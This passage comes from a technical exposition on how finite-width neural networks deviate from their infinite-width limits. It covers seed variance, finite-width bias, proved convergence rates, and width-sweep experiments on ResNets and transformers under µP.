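The action S is highest at its saddle point, q = 1, which is the infinite-width value. The more sharply S curves there, the closer finite networks tend to be to that value. The propagator Σ is minus the inverse of the second derivative of S at q = 1. That derivative is −½, so Σ = 2, and dividing by N gives the variance over seeds, 2/N. In a trained network, Σ is a large matrix that also contains covariances, such as the tendency of seeds with a large kernel early in training to have a large output later.

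For any kernel entry or prediction, the expansion gives

variance over seeds = Σ/N + terms of order 1/N²
mean over seeds = infinite-width value + b/N + terms of order 1/N²

The number b does not depend on width. Fluctuations of size 1/√N can cancel when averaged over seeds, but their squares are never negative, so they shift the mean. In the gradient step, for example, the new output contains the term −f₀²/2, which averages −1/(2N). A peak in S that falls off faster on one side can also shift the mean.

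Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate Σ for a trained network from two quantities. The first is the noise that each kernel would have if everything else stayed at its infinite-width value. For the average of u², this is ⟨u⁴⟩ − ⟨u²⟩² = 3 − 1 = 2. The second is a table of sensitivities, which record how much a disturbance in one kernel or prediction changes the others. Combining the two shows how the noise spreads through the layers and through time.

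The full calculation is infeasible for realistic training because, with P examples and T time steps, the matrix has on the order of T⁴P⁴ entries, or 10¹⁶ for 100 examples and 100 steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore solved special cases, mainly lazy networks, networks with one hidden layer and deep linear networks. Their derivation of the expansion, like that of their infinite-width theory, is not a formal proof.

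### Predictions for two seeds and two widths

Suppose two networks of width 128, trained from different random seeds, typically differ by 0.4 in a logit, the raw score a classifier gives to a label. Width 2048 is 16 times larger, so the leading-order theory predicts a typical difference of 0.4/√16 = 0.1. The same 1/√width scaling applies to each entry of a feature kernel.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) behaves differently because it is a cosine. The angle between two seeds' centered kernels shrinks like 1/√N, and one minus the cosine of a small angle is about half the angle squared. On a fixed set of inputs, 1 − CKA should therefore shrink like 1/N. With illustrative values at width 128, the predictions are:

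| Quantity | Scaling | Width 128 | Width 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in a logit between two seeds | 1/√N | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Difference in a kernel entry between two seeds | 1/√N | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 − CKA between two seeds | 1/N | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Distance of the seed-averaged logit from its limit | 1/N | 0.08 | 0.005 |

If the initial weights of two networks with widths N₁ and N₂ are independent, the expected squared difference between their predictions is

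Σ(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) + b²(1/N₁ − 1/N₂)²

The narrower network contributes most of this difference, so comparing a network of width 128 with one of width 2048 is nearly the same as comparing the width-128 network with the limit. The Σ term is the initialization variance, and the b term is the finite-width bias.

These predictions apply at widths where the leading terms dominate, and some measured exponents differ from 1. The values of Σ and b also depend on the task, depth and training length.

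### How kernel noise reaches the predictions

In the lazy regime, each seed has its own neural tangent kernel K, which stays fixed during training. With one training example, the error decays as e^(−Kt). In the linear example network, K is the average of u² plus the average of v², with the width scaling factored out. It equals 2 at infinite width and 2 ± 0.2 across seeds at N = 100. At time t = ½, the error is 0.37 for a seed with K = 2, 0.33 for K = 2.2 and 0.41 for K = 1.8. By t = 3, all three errors are below 0.005.

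Predictions for a training example vary most across seeds partway through training, then converge as every network fits the example. For a test example, they still vary however long training lasts, because each prediction ends at the target times K⋆/K, where K⋆ is the kernel between the test and training examples, and this ratio differs from seed to seed.

When features change during training, noise in the predictions also affects the kernels, because each kernel changes at a rate that depends on the remaining error. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that this feedback reduces the noise overall in networks with one hidden layer.

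The linear example shows why. During continuous-time training, K² − 4γ₀²f² stays constant, where γ₀ is the feature-learning strength. If the output starts near 0 and ends at 1, the kernel therefore ends at √(K² + 4γ₀²), with K its starting value. For γ₀ = 1:

| Kernel before training | Kernel after training |
|---|---|
| 1.8 (10% below average) | 2.69 (5% below) |
| 2.0 | 2.83 |
| 2.2 (10% above average) | 2.97 (5% above) |

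Training adds the same amount to the squared kernel of every seed, so the random variation between seeds becomes a smaller share of the total. For small fluctuations, the relative spread falls by a factor of 1 + γ₀². A network that learns features strongly therefore ends up closer to its infinite-width limit than a lazy network of the same width.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on 1,000 networks, each with 256 tanh neurons and trained on one example. The theory accurately predicted how the variances of the training error, the test prediction and the kernel changed during training. As the width N increased, the average squared distance from the infinite-width values fell as 1/N. With stronger feature learning (larger γ₀), the variance of the training error peaked earlier and lower, and the test predictions of different seeds ended closer together. The noise injected into the kernel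 grew with γ₀, but the kernel also grew and the error vanished sooner, which suppressed the noise's effect.

The agreement also held at large learning rates. Gradient descent on one example becomes unstable once the kernel K exceeds 2/η. In networks with strong feature learning, K often rises to this threshold and then oscillates around it, a regime known as the edge of stability. In networks of width 500, the variance over seeds fell during training even after K had reached the threshold.

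### Depth and the amount of data

Each layer computes its kernel from the noisy kernel below it and adds its own noise. In an untrained linear network, the relative variance of the feature kernel after ℓ layers is about 2ℓ/N. At width N = 100, the relative standard deviation is 14% in the first hidden layer and 29% in the fourth. Noise in the gradient kernels accumulates from the output back to the input.

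Bordelon and Pehlevan solved a linear network of depth 4 with one training example and found that stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error. It also widened the gap in variance between early and late layers. The kernels grew faster than their noise, however, so their signal-to-noise ratio improved. Stronger feature learning therefore brings the deep kernels closer to the limit in relative terms, but it does not do so for every quantity at every point in training.

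More training data makes the leading-order theory less accurate. The error on each of P training examples fluctuates by about 1/√N between seeds, so the sum of the squared fluctuations is of order P/N. For a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan increased P while holding the total size of the targets fixed, so the infinite-width network had the same signal to learn at every P. Its error is zero along the P − 1 directions unrelated to the targets, but a finite network's error fluctuates along all of them. The leading-order approximation failed when P became comparable to N, because terms such as (P/N)² were no longer small.

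In online training, the same linear network has a variance of order D/N, where D is the input dimension and N is the width. The variance no longer scales with the number of examples seen, but the width still has to be large compared with D to keep it small. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance in both cases.

### Convolutional networks that train at different speeds

To test how well this holds in a realistic task, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained depth-6 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They used eight seeds at each width and gave every seed the same batches in the same order. Wider networks had lower training and test errors, even after the researchers averaged the logits of all eight seeds at each width.

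The training loss of the averaged narrow networks fell along roughly the same curve as that of the wide networks, but more slowly. Because this delay remains after averaging, it is a finite-width bias. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute it to a change of order 1/N in the average neural tangent kernel, which sets the speed of training.

They fitted each averaged training loss to C exp(−R_N t), where R_N is the decay rate at width N. For wide networks, R_N was linear in 1/N, as the theory predicts. Below a width of about 100, the relation curved, a sign that the 1/N² term had become important. On a subset of only 64 images, the relation was linear, consistent with the finding that more data strengthens the higher-order terms. When they measured time in units of 1/R_N, the averaged training losses at different widths coincided.

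At the same training step, the wider networks varied more between seeds because they had learned faster. When the averaged networks had equal training accuracy, the wider ones consistently varied less. Comparing widths at equal steps therefore mixes differences in what the networks have learned with differences in how quickly they learn it.

In a separate experiment at width 64, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that networks with stronger feature learning (larger γ₀) varied less between seeds throughout training. Training and test accuracy barely changed across the values of γ₀ they tried, although the final feature kernels differed considerably.

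### Proved rates for a fixed number of steps

Theorems about finite networks mostly give upper bounds, which may be far larger than the actual error. For networks at initialization, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the distance of both outputs and kernels from the limit by a constant times the sum of 1/√(width) over the hidden layers. The theorem covers architectures that reuse weights, and an extension covers attention. The theorem does not cover feature learning.

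*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the rate to trained networks, including those trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Its central theorem shows that the averages computed during training differ from their limits by about 1/√N, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of N. This matches the 1/N variance of the expansion. Like the limit theorems, the theorem holds only for a fixed number of training steps.

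Residual networks have three sizes that can grow: the depth L, the dimension D of the residual stream (the width N of a transformer) and the number M of hidden units in each block. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, found that depth can do some of the work of width. If each block's contribution carries a factor 1/(LM), the signal at the end of the network is an average over all LM units instead of over the M units in one layer. For fixed D, and after a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference from the limit is at most of order

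1/L + 1/√(LM)

After 100 steps, the measured errors followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), where M is the number of hidden units per block and the two coefficients were fitted to the data. The first term comes from replacing a continuous depth with L separate layers, and the second is sampling noise. Both terms shrink as L grows, so even networks with a single hidden unit per block approach the infinite-width limit. With M = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.024 at depth 100 and 0.0071 at depth 1,000.

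The 1/L scaling matters here. Chizat notes that under the 1/√L scaling of depth-µP, each block becomes linear in its own weights as depth grows, which is a form of lazy training inside the block. Larger multipliers also amplify the sampling noise. If the multiplier is α/(LM), with α much larger than 1, the noise term becomes α/√(LM).

Chizat's bound for standard two-layer blocks also shows the effect of D, and *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) adds the limit in which D itself grows, for embedding matrices that stay fixed during training. Slides of the same title by Chaintron give the combined result. For gradient descent with clipped gradients, the error after k steps is, with high probability, at most a constant c_k times

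1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

For a transformer-like shape with L = 100, D = 10,000 and M = 4D, the three terms of the bound are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01, leaving out a logarithm that depends on the required probability. If D and M double together, only the last term shrinks, because D/M stays the same. Widening can still bring networks of a fixed depth closer together, because they have their own infinite-width limit, whereas the bound measures the distance to a network that is both infinitely deep and infinitely wide.

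If all three sizes can be chosen freely, the best bound falls like P^(−1/6), where P = LMD is now the parameter budget. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many parameters. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) gives a simpler description of the joint limit and also allows the input and output dimensions to grow. For long training runs, the main obstacle is the constant c_k, because it depends on the number of steps.

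### Why the bounds deteriorate with training time

The standard proof follows each neuron of the finite network alongside a copy that starts from the same weights but moves in the infinite-width field. The field of the finite network is wrong by about 1/√N, which pushes the two apart. Once apart, they also receive different gradients. If this feedback can increase the gap at a rate proportional to its size, the gap E obeys, in suitable units,

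dE/dt ≤ E + 1/√N, so E ≤ (eᵗ − 1)/√N

At N = 10,000 the bound is 0.017 at t = 1 and 1.5 at t = 5. This argument, known as Grönwall's inequality, assumes worst-case feedback at every moment. It explains the factor e^(CT) in Mei and colleagues' bound.

Some problems need much more time than such a bound allows. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) consider targets that depend on a d-dimensional input only through one hidden direction. Finding that direction can take time that grows as a power of d, and the exponential bound would then require exponentially many neurons. They proved that a number of neurons polynomial in d is enough for a class of these problems. Their proof requires that the landscape around each correct neuron is strongly convex, so that nearby neurons converge to it, and that disturbing one neuron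 has little effect on the others on average.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the bound's dependence on training time when the loss falls fast enough. The feedback that separates a neuron from its copy is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining loss, so it shrinks to zero as the infinitely wide network fits the target. If the loss above its minimum falls faster than 1/t², the total amplification stays finite however long training runs. If the loss falls like t^(−c), the squared difference in predictions is at most of order N^(−min(1, c/6)), with a factor polynomial in d. At c = 3 this gives 1/√N, and the full rate of 1/N requires c ≥ 6. The result applies to ordinary gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. The loss fell fast enough in several synthetic tasks with smooth targets.

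Even then, the bound covers only predictions, and individual neurons may keep drifting. Glasgow and Bruna illustrate this with a gap X that obeys

dX/dt = −λX + √λ ε

and changes the prediction by √λ X. The gap approaches ε/√λ, while the change in the prediction never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the neurons end up a distance of 1 from their copies and the prediction moves by only 0.01. Networks can therefore agree closely in what they compute while their weights differ by a large amount.

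### What noisy training buys

Another way to control the error at all times is to add random noise to every gradient step, a method called mean-field Langevin dynamics. The noise makes the effect of small disturbances fade, so errors from finite width need not build up. The proofs require a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that makes the distribution of neurons approach its equilibrium exponentially fast. Under this condition, the finite-width error stays below C/N throughout training.

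The constant C can be enormous. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) notes that standard estimates of the log-Sobolev constant suggest an error that grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker. If C grew like e^(1/λ), with λ the noise strength, it would be about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 485 million at λ = 0.05. The condition can also replace an exponentially large width with an exponentially long running time, as Glasgow and colleagues point out. In *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026), the bounds that hold at all times also need stronger assumptions than those that hold up to a fixed time.

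Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, announces a squared error of order 1/N that is uniform in time. But the theorem concerns noisy training of networks with one hidden layer over a fixed time horizon, and for non-convex problems Xodarev assumes the log-Sobolev inequality instead of proving it. The theorem gives no rate for deep μP networks trained in the usual way.

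In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) avoid training time by studying Bayesian networks, which consider all possible parameter settings and weight each by how well it fits the data. They prove that, for targets that are simple enough in a precise sense, some network of polynomial width closely matches the infinite-width solution on every input. They do not claim that gradient descent would find that network.

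## Experiments that train the same network at many widths

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to tell whether a real task needs a width of 500 or 50,000, so researchers train the same network at several widths and check how quickly the results stop changing as width increases. The cleanest test compares finite networks with the infinite-width network itself, but it only works for models simple enough that researchers can calculate the limit.

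### Tasks with a calculated limit

Yang and Hu calculated the µP limit for Word2Vec and Omniglot, using linear networks with one hidden layer. With d inputs and dₒ outputs, the infinite-width version of such a network trains like a linear network of width d + dₒ whose initial weights are set in a fixed diagonal pattern instead of drawn at random. A Word2Vec model with a vocabulary of 71,291 words has one input and one output for each word, so a network of width 142,582 can reproduce its infinite-width limit.

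Word2Vec takes the words around a gap in a sentence and scores candidates for the missing word. Its hidden layer gives each word a vector, and a standard test of these vectors uses analogies, such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" The model computes h(man) − h(woman) + h(queen), and its answer is the remaining word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. Yang and Hu trained on text8, the first 100 million characters of a cleaned copy of Wikipedia from 2006, and on a larger extract called fil9. The models answered the following shares of analogies correctly:

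| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, µP | Infinite width, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

In the lazy limit, the word vectors are random, so each answer is a guess from the whole vocabulary. At width 1,024, the feature-learning networks are within 0.8 percentage points of their limit on both texts. Making the network four times as wide cut the gap to the limit by a factor of 2.3 on text8 and 2.9 on fil9. If the gap were proportional to 1/width, it would have shrunk by a factor of 4, but two widths are too few to estimate an exponent.

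Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the test, a network gets one labelled drawing of each of five unfamiliar characters and has to classify new drawings of them, so guessing scores 20%. Yang and Hu first trained their networks on many such tasks with MAML, a method that looks for weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. The linear network scored 41.68% in the lazy limit, while a feature-learning network with eight neurons scored 64.54%. As the width grew, the scores rose toward that of the µP limit. The linear µP limit also beat the lazy limits of networks with a ReLU nonlinearity, so learning features mattered more on this task than having a nonlinearity. Yang and Hu tuned the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate separately for each model, so the results compare the best score at each width,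 not networks trained under identical settings.

Nonlinear networks can be further from their limit than linear networks of the same width. In the short runs that Yang and Hu used to check their theory, networks with a quadratic activation function converged to their limit more slowly than linear ones as width increased. Squaring produces more extreme activations, which make averages over neurons noisier.

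*Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* reduces the computation needed by changing the training procedure. It uses a form of projected gradient descent, whose infinite-width limit is roughly another network that grows as training appends gradients to its weights. On CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, this limit outperformed finite networks trained without the projection. Because the training procedures differed, the comparison doesn't measure how far those finite networks were from their own infinite-width limit.

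### The main width sweep

Nobody has a practical way to calculate the limit of a full-sized image classifier or language model over a whole training run. Vyas and colleagues therefore used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the limit. They call a property consistent if, beyond some width, all its values lie within a small interval with high probability. In practice, they checked whether the difference between one width and the next shrank as width increased, and whether narrow networks approached the widest one.

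| Data | Network | Task | Optimizer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet-18 | classify small images | SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.05 | one pass: 20,000 batches of 250 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | classify photographs | Adam, peak learning rate 0.008 | repeated passes with heavy distortion |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | transformer with 4 layers | fill in masked words | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | one pass in batches of 32 |
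| C4 (web text) | GPT-2-style transformer with 125 million parameters at its base width | predict the next word | settings from a public training recipe | 2.5 billion tokens |

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network in which each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. For CIFAR-5m, Vyas and colleagues replaced its batch normalization with layer normalization. Batch normalization rescales activations using the other images in the batch, so a network that uses it computes a slightly different function in training than in testing.

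The µP rules set the initial weights and learning rates relative to a base network, which had 64 channels in the ImageNet runs. Vyas and colleagues also repeated the Wikitext-103 runs with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.5. The narrow transformers again approached the wide ones, and SGD was competitive with Adam, which surprised the researchers.

### Losses and individual predictions

On CIFAR-5m, networks with a width of about 128 or more had almost the same loss throughout the pass. On ImageNet, a width of about 512 was nearly enough for the losses to match this closely over four passes. The transformers on Wikitext-103 needed a width of about 4,000 for a single pass. Practitioners use widths in this range, and some transformers had hidden widths of about 4,000 by 2019. On C4, the loss curves coincided early in training and separated later, with wider networks staying together for longer.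 Vyas and colleagues lacked the computing resources to explore the C4 models in more detail.

ImageNet required about four times the width that CIFAR-5m did, even though training used slightly fewer images. Four passes through the ImageNet subset come to 4.2 million images, compared with the five million in CIFAR-5m. ImageNet probably required more width because it is the harder task, although the optimizers also differed.

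Two networks with equal losses can still make different predictions. For example, two classifiers may each get 90% of images right but fail on different ones. Vyas and colleagues therefore followed the logit of the correct answer for one fixed test image or masked word. On all three datasets, the logits at the largest widths stayed close together during training. They also measured the root-mean-square distance between each network's correct-answer logits and those of the widest network over many test points, including 100 masked words for Wikitext-103. This distance fell steadily with width, as did the distance between each width and the next.

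Comparing logits is a stricter test than comparing predicted probabilities, because two networks can have different logits and still predict the same probabilities. For example, adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

Some of the remaining distance could come from the networks' random initial outputs. To check, Vyas and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks with the initial outputs set to zero. The distances of the width-128 and width-256 networks from the width-512 network hardly changed, so the initial outputs contribute little. The control does not remove every effect of the random seed, because the hidden weights must still start at random values for the network to train properly.

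### Inside the networks

The theory predicts that a layer's neurons follow the same distribution at every width. Vyas and colleagues tested this by plotting histograms of the preactivations in the final block of the CIFAR-5m networks, using eight seeds at each width. The histograms were Gaussian before training. Training shifted them and made them clearly non-Gaussian, but they still had nearly the same shape at every width. Lazy networks would have kept the Gaussian shape, so the shape shared across widths was learned.

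The transformers give weaker evidence on this point. Their preactivations stayed close to Gaussian after training on Wikitext-103, and training mainly changed the Gaussian's parameters, such as its variance.

Vyas and colleagues also plotted the feature kernels of each block in the trained ResNets, and these matched across widths even in fine detail. The centered kernel alignment (CKA) with the widest network rose towards 1 as the width grew. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that training produced the structure in the kernels. The final layer's kernel had very little structure at initialization, but after 20 passes through the data, when the networks were about 95% accurate, networks of all widths had similar, structured kernels. These networks saw the same images repeatedly, so moderate repetition does not prevent agreement, although longer repetition can, as the next section describes.

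Attention matrices can be compared across widths without kernels, because their size depends only on the length of the text. An attention matrix records how much each position in a text draws on every other position, so a text of 128 tokens gives a 128 × 128 matrix. In the Wikitext-103 transformers, these matrices became nearly identical as width increased, for sequences of both 35 and 128 tokens. The kernels of the feedforward layers also converged.

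Vyas and colleagues also compared the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space. In a run of only a few hundred steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 2,000 images, the sharpness behaved similarly across widths, rising steadily and then fluctuating around a final value. In another run, with a learning rate of 0.3 and batches of 32, the loss jumped from batch to batch. Early in training, even these jumps coincided across widths, which was possible only because all the networks received the same batches in the same order.

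### Runs without µP

To test whether the agreement depends on µP, Vyas and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under mean-field and NTK scaling, choosing the constants so that the two versions were identical at width 128. They measured test error and the alignment of the neural tangent kernel with the correct labels.

Under mean-field scaling, both quantities approached their limits quickly, and wider networks trained slightly faster. Under NTK scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, performed worse and had kernels that aligned less with the labels. This is because features move in proportion to 1/√N under NTK scaling, so a network of width 2,048 moves its features only a quarter as far as one of width 128. NTK-scaled networks behave consistently across widths only when they are so wide that they have almost stopped learning features.

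A smaller experiment compared the two scalings at a learning rate close to the largest stable value. Three-layer fully connected networks learned a quadratic function of points on a sphere from batches of ten examples. With α = 1/√N, the loss curves matched across widths, including the fluctuations caused by the small batches. With α = 1 and a learning rate independent of width, narrow networks learned features faster and the loss curves differed across widths.

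Networks of different widths disagreed more under standard parametrization. ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m had loss spikes whose timing and size depended on width. On Wikitext-103, the loss of the widest transformers stayed flat because the learning rate was too high for them. Among the transformers that did train, the logits did not get steadily closer to those of the widest network as width increased.

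These last runs used the same learning rate at every width, although the best learning rate under standard parametrization changes with width. The comparison is therefore not entirely fair, because it sets well-tuned networks against badly tuned ones. The runs show that standard parametrization breaks the agreement when the settings stay fixed, but they don't measure how similar the networks would be if each width had its own best learning rate.

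Networks with standard parametrization also learn features in practice, even though Yang and Hu's analysis predicts lazy training at infinite width. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes this to their finite width and to learning rates above those that are stable in the infinite-width analysis. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) describes a practical infinite-width limit in which standard parametrization still learns features. This limit relies on cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, under which logits can grow with width without making training unstable, because larger logits mainly make predictions more confident.

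In such a limit, hidden layers could agree across widths, but raw logits could not, because they keep growing. For hidden layers to agree, the size of their feature updates must not depend on width. µP guarantees this, although there may be other ways to achieve it. For logits to agree, the output must also stay bounded.

### Weak points of the design

The distance to the widest network understates the distance to the infinite-width limit, because the widest network is also biased. Close agreement near the upper end of a sweep is therefore partly guaranteed. Suppose that a quantity has a bias of 1/√N at width N and that the widest network has 1,024 neurons. The bias is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.031 at width 1,024, so the measured difference is only 0.013. If the bias were 1/N, the measured difference at width 512 would be half the true one.

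Comparing each width with the next avoids singling out one network, but shrinking differences don't prove that a limit exists. If successive doublings of the width changed a quantity by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the changes would shrink towards zero while their sum grew forever. Vyas and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and answer it with a fit. They modelled the training loss as

Loss = C N^(−β) + D

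where D is the loss at infinite width. The formula fitted the ImageNet losses after two passes and the Wikitext-103 losses after one pass very well (R² above 0.99), with β well above zero. This makes endless slow drift unlikely for the loss, though it remains an extrapolation from finite widths. The Word2Vec and Omniglot results don't have this problem, and neither do the kernels that Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated for ten CIFAR-10 images, but those are much simpler cases.

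Another weakness is that Vyas and colleagues averaged the ResNet kernels over random seeds before comparing them. Averaging the kernels of eight width-64 networks gives exactly the kernel of one 512-neuron layer made by placing the eight trained layers side by side. This reduces the random variation in each entry by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but does not remove the finite-width bias. The averaged kernels are therefore good evidence that this bias is small, but weaker evidence that two individual networks agree. The preactivation histograms have the same limitation because they pool neurons from eight networks.

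This objection does not apply to the loss curves of single networks. At large widths, a single network also performed about as well as an average of several, which suggests that the differences between seeds were small there. The plots of individual logits also help, since their error bars show the spread across seeds.

CKA's chance level also rises with width, and averaging kernels over seeds raises it further because it has the same effect as widening the layer. By the approximation in the first section, two 512-neuron layers of pure noise score about 0.34 on 1,000 inputs, and the score rises to 0.80 if each kernel is averaged over eight such layers. Trained layers have lower chance levels than noise, but the plots of the kernels are still more convincing than the scores, since chance would not reproduce the same pattern of similarities between different images. The losses, logits, histograms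 and sharpness do not involve CKA.

A network's function only loosely constrains its kernels, so comparing kernels is informative even when the predictions agree. For example, adding a neuron with an output weight of zero does not change the predictions, but the neuron's activations still enter the feature kernel. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that the set of kernels compatible with a given function grows as neurons are added. The range of their possible similarity scores also grows, until it reaches a maximum. Wide networks can therefore differ more internally than narrow ones, but they still agree because of how they are initialized and trained.

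### Later width sweeps

Few studies seem to have repeated the comparison of internal representations across widths, even though it can require little compute. A full sweep on Wikitext-103 by Vyas and colleagues used the equivalent of about eight days on one A100, a data-center GPU from 2020.

The closest follow-up is *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024). Bordelon and Pehlevan also worked on the 2023 study, so the follow-up is not an independent replication. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which compute separate attention matrices in parallel. The model's width is the number of heads times the size of each head, so a transformer can be widened by adding heads or by enlarging them. The 2024 paper concerns both methods. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and made each one larger.

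Bordelon and colleagues found that, as attention heads grow, a stable feature-learning limit under SGD requires the µP rule, which divides the inner products inside a head by the head's size instead of the usual square root of its size. A side effect is that all heads in a layer follow the same path in this limit, so the layer acts as if it had a single head. The researchers saw this in vision transformers with 16 heads after 2,500 training steps on CIFAR-5m. As head size increased, the variance between heads fell in proportion to one over the square of the head size under the µP rule, but did not fall under the usual rule.

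The near-identical attention matrices in the 2023 study may therefore depend on how its transformers were widened. If the number of heads increases and their size stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another. The distribution of heads and the kernels of the residual stream then converge, but individual heads do not. Developers of large language models usually add heads, so for those models the theory predicts that the distribution of heads will match across widths.

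Bordelon and colleagues also trained vision transformers for a full pass through CIFAR-5m with SGD and momentum. They started from a model with 4 layers and 16 heads of size 16, then increased the number of heads, the head size or the depth. In all cases, the kernels at the end of the residual stream were similar after training. The deeper models show most clearly that this similarity was not simply left over from initialization. With 64 layers, the kernel before training looked quite different from that of the 4-layer model, and the loss fell more slowly at first, but the trained kernels ended up similar.

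The same study trained small language models on C4 for 10,000 steps with Adam. The base model had 8 heads of size 8, for a width of 64. The two wide versions had either 128 heads of size 8 or 8 heads of size 128, for a width of 1,024. After training, the wide versions had extremely similar kernels, both across different texts and across the tokens of one text. But the models were weak. When only the number of heads grew, the loss seemed to level off at about 5, which is equivalent to choosing between roughly 150 equally likely tokens.

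Networks with similar residual-stream kernels on a sample of text can also perform differently. Increasing the head size lowered the loss much more under the usual attention rule than under the µP rule, but the kernels under the two rules differed only slightly.

Two other sweeps support the general pattern in much simpler settings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers to classify points in a plane by their angle, at widths from 16 to 256 and with 20 seeds per width. Pairs of wider networks had closer predictions, with less variation from pair to pair, and more similar representations. The compared representation had two dimensions at every width, so the trend cannot be explained by wider layers scoring higher by chance. The study kept only networks with accuracy above 90%. With six classes, this removed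 four of the 20 networks at width 16 and none at width 256, which probably made the narrow networks look more alike than they were. The experiment did not test µP, and it compared only networks of equal width.

*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) compared predictive coding with ordinary backpropagation at different widths. In predictive coding, a network first adjusts its activations to reduce prediction errors between neighbouring layers, then changes its weights. In five-layer linear networks with a feature-learning parametrization, the results of predictive coding approached those of backpropagation as the width grew. The task was a toy problem with two labels, and the experiment did not compare the features learned at different widths.

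The kernel comparisons for transformers by Vyas and colleagues and by Bordelon and colleagues used only SGD and Adam, so they don't show whether representations agree equally well across widths under newer optimizers such as Muon, which makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in all directions. Because the optimizer determines which features grow fastest, agreement under Adam is not strong evidence for agreement under Muon.

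## Where agreement across widths breaks down

The agreement in these width sweeps weakened as training went on. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, Vyas and colleagues found that networks of very different widths followed the same loss curve at first. Narrower networks left this curve earlier and had higher loss from then on. The width needed to match the limit therefore depends on how long training lasts. For example, a network may be wide enough for the first 1,000 steps but too narrow for the first 10,000.

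The curves for different widths can separate gradually. Vyas and colleagues note that the 1/N correction to the average neural tangent kernel K acts throughout training, so its effect on the error builds up. In a lazy network with one training example, the error shrinks as e^(−Kt), so lowering K by 0.01 multiplies the error by e^(0.01t). This makes the error 1% larger at t = 1 and about 170% larger at t = 100.

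### What averaging over seeds removes

The gap between a narrow network and the limit consists of initialization variance and finite-width bias. If f is one network's output and f̄ is the average over all seeds, then for squared error

expected loss of one network = loss of f̄ + average of (f − f̄)²

The last term is the variance, and the bias is the loss of f̄ minus the loss of the infinitely wide network. For classifiers and language models, Vyas and colleagues averaged the logits and compared cross-entropy losses in the same way. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of E independent networks, has 1/E of the variance of a single network but the same bias.

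The single gradient step from the earlier sections shows why an ensemble differs from a wide network with the same total number of neurons. The target output was 1:

| | Total neurons | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of width 100 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Average of eight networks of width 100 | 800 | 0.995 | 0.036 |
| One network of width 800 | 800 | 0.9994 | 0.036 |

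The ensemble and the wide network vary equally between seeds, but the wide network's mean is eight times closer to the target. The ensemble's mean would be 0.995 even with a million networks of width 100. All 800 neurons in the wide network respond to one shared error, while each group of 100 in the ensemble responds to its own network's error, which includes that network's random initial output.

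A shift of 0.005 matters more when the networks are still far from the target, even though it is small next to a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the infinitely wide network misses its target by 0.5 and the average narrow network misses by 0.505. The squared error then rises from 0.25 to 0.255, an increase of about half the 0.01 that variance adds to the loss of a single network. Both contributions are proportional to 1/N, so the theory does not imply that variance must dominate.

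Bias was much larger than variance in the experiments that used a single pass over the data or a few passes over heavily distorted data. Averaging narrow networks helped by removing variance, but one wide network still outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

Bigger ensembles would probably not have changed this result. After two passes through ImageNet, ensembles of three, four and five networks gave nearly identical curves of loss against width. Summarizing this work in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) also conclude that bias accounts for most of the gap between finite and infinite models.

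### Width exponents that depend on the task

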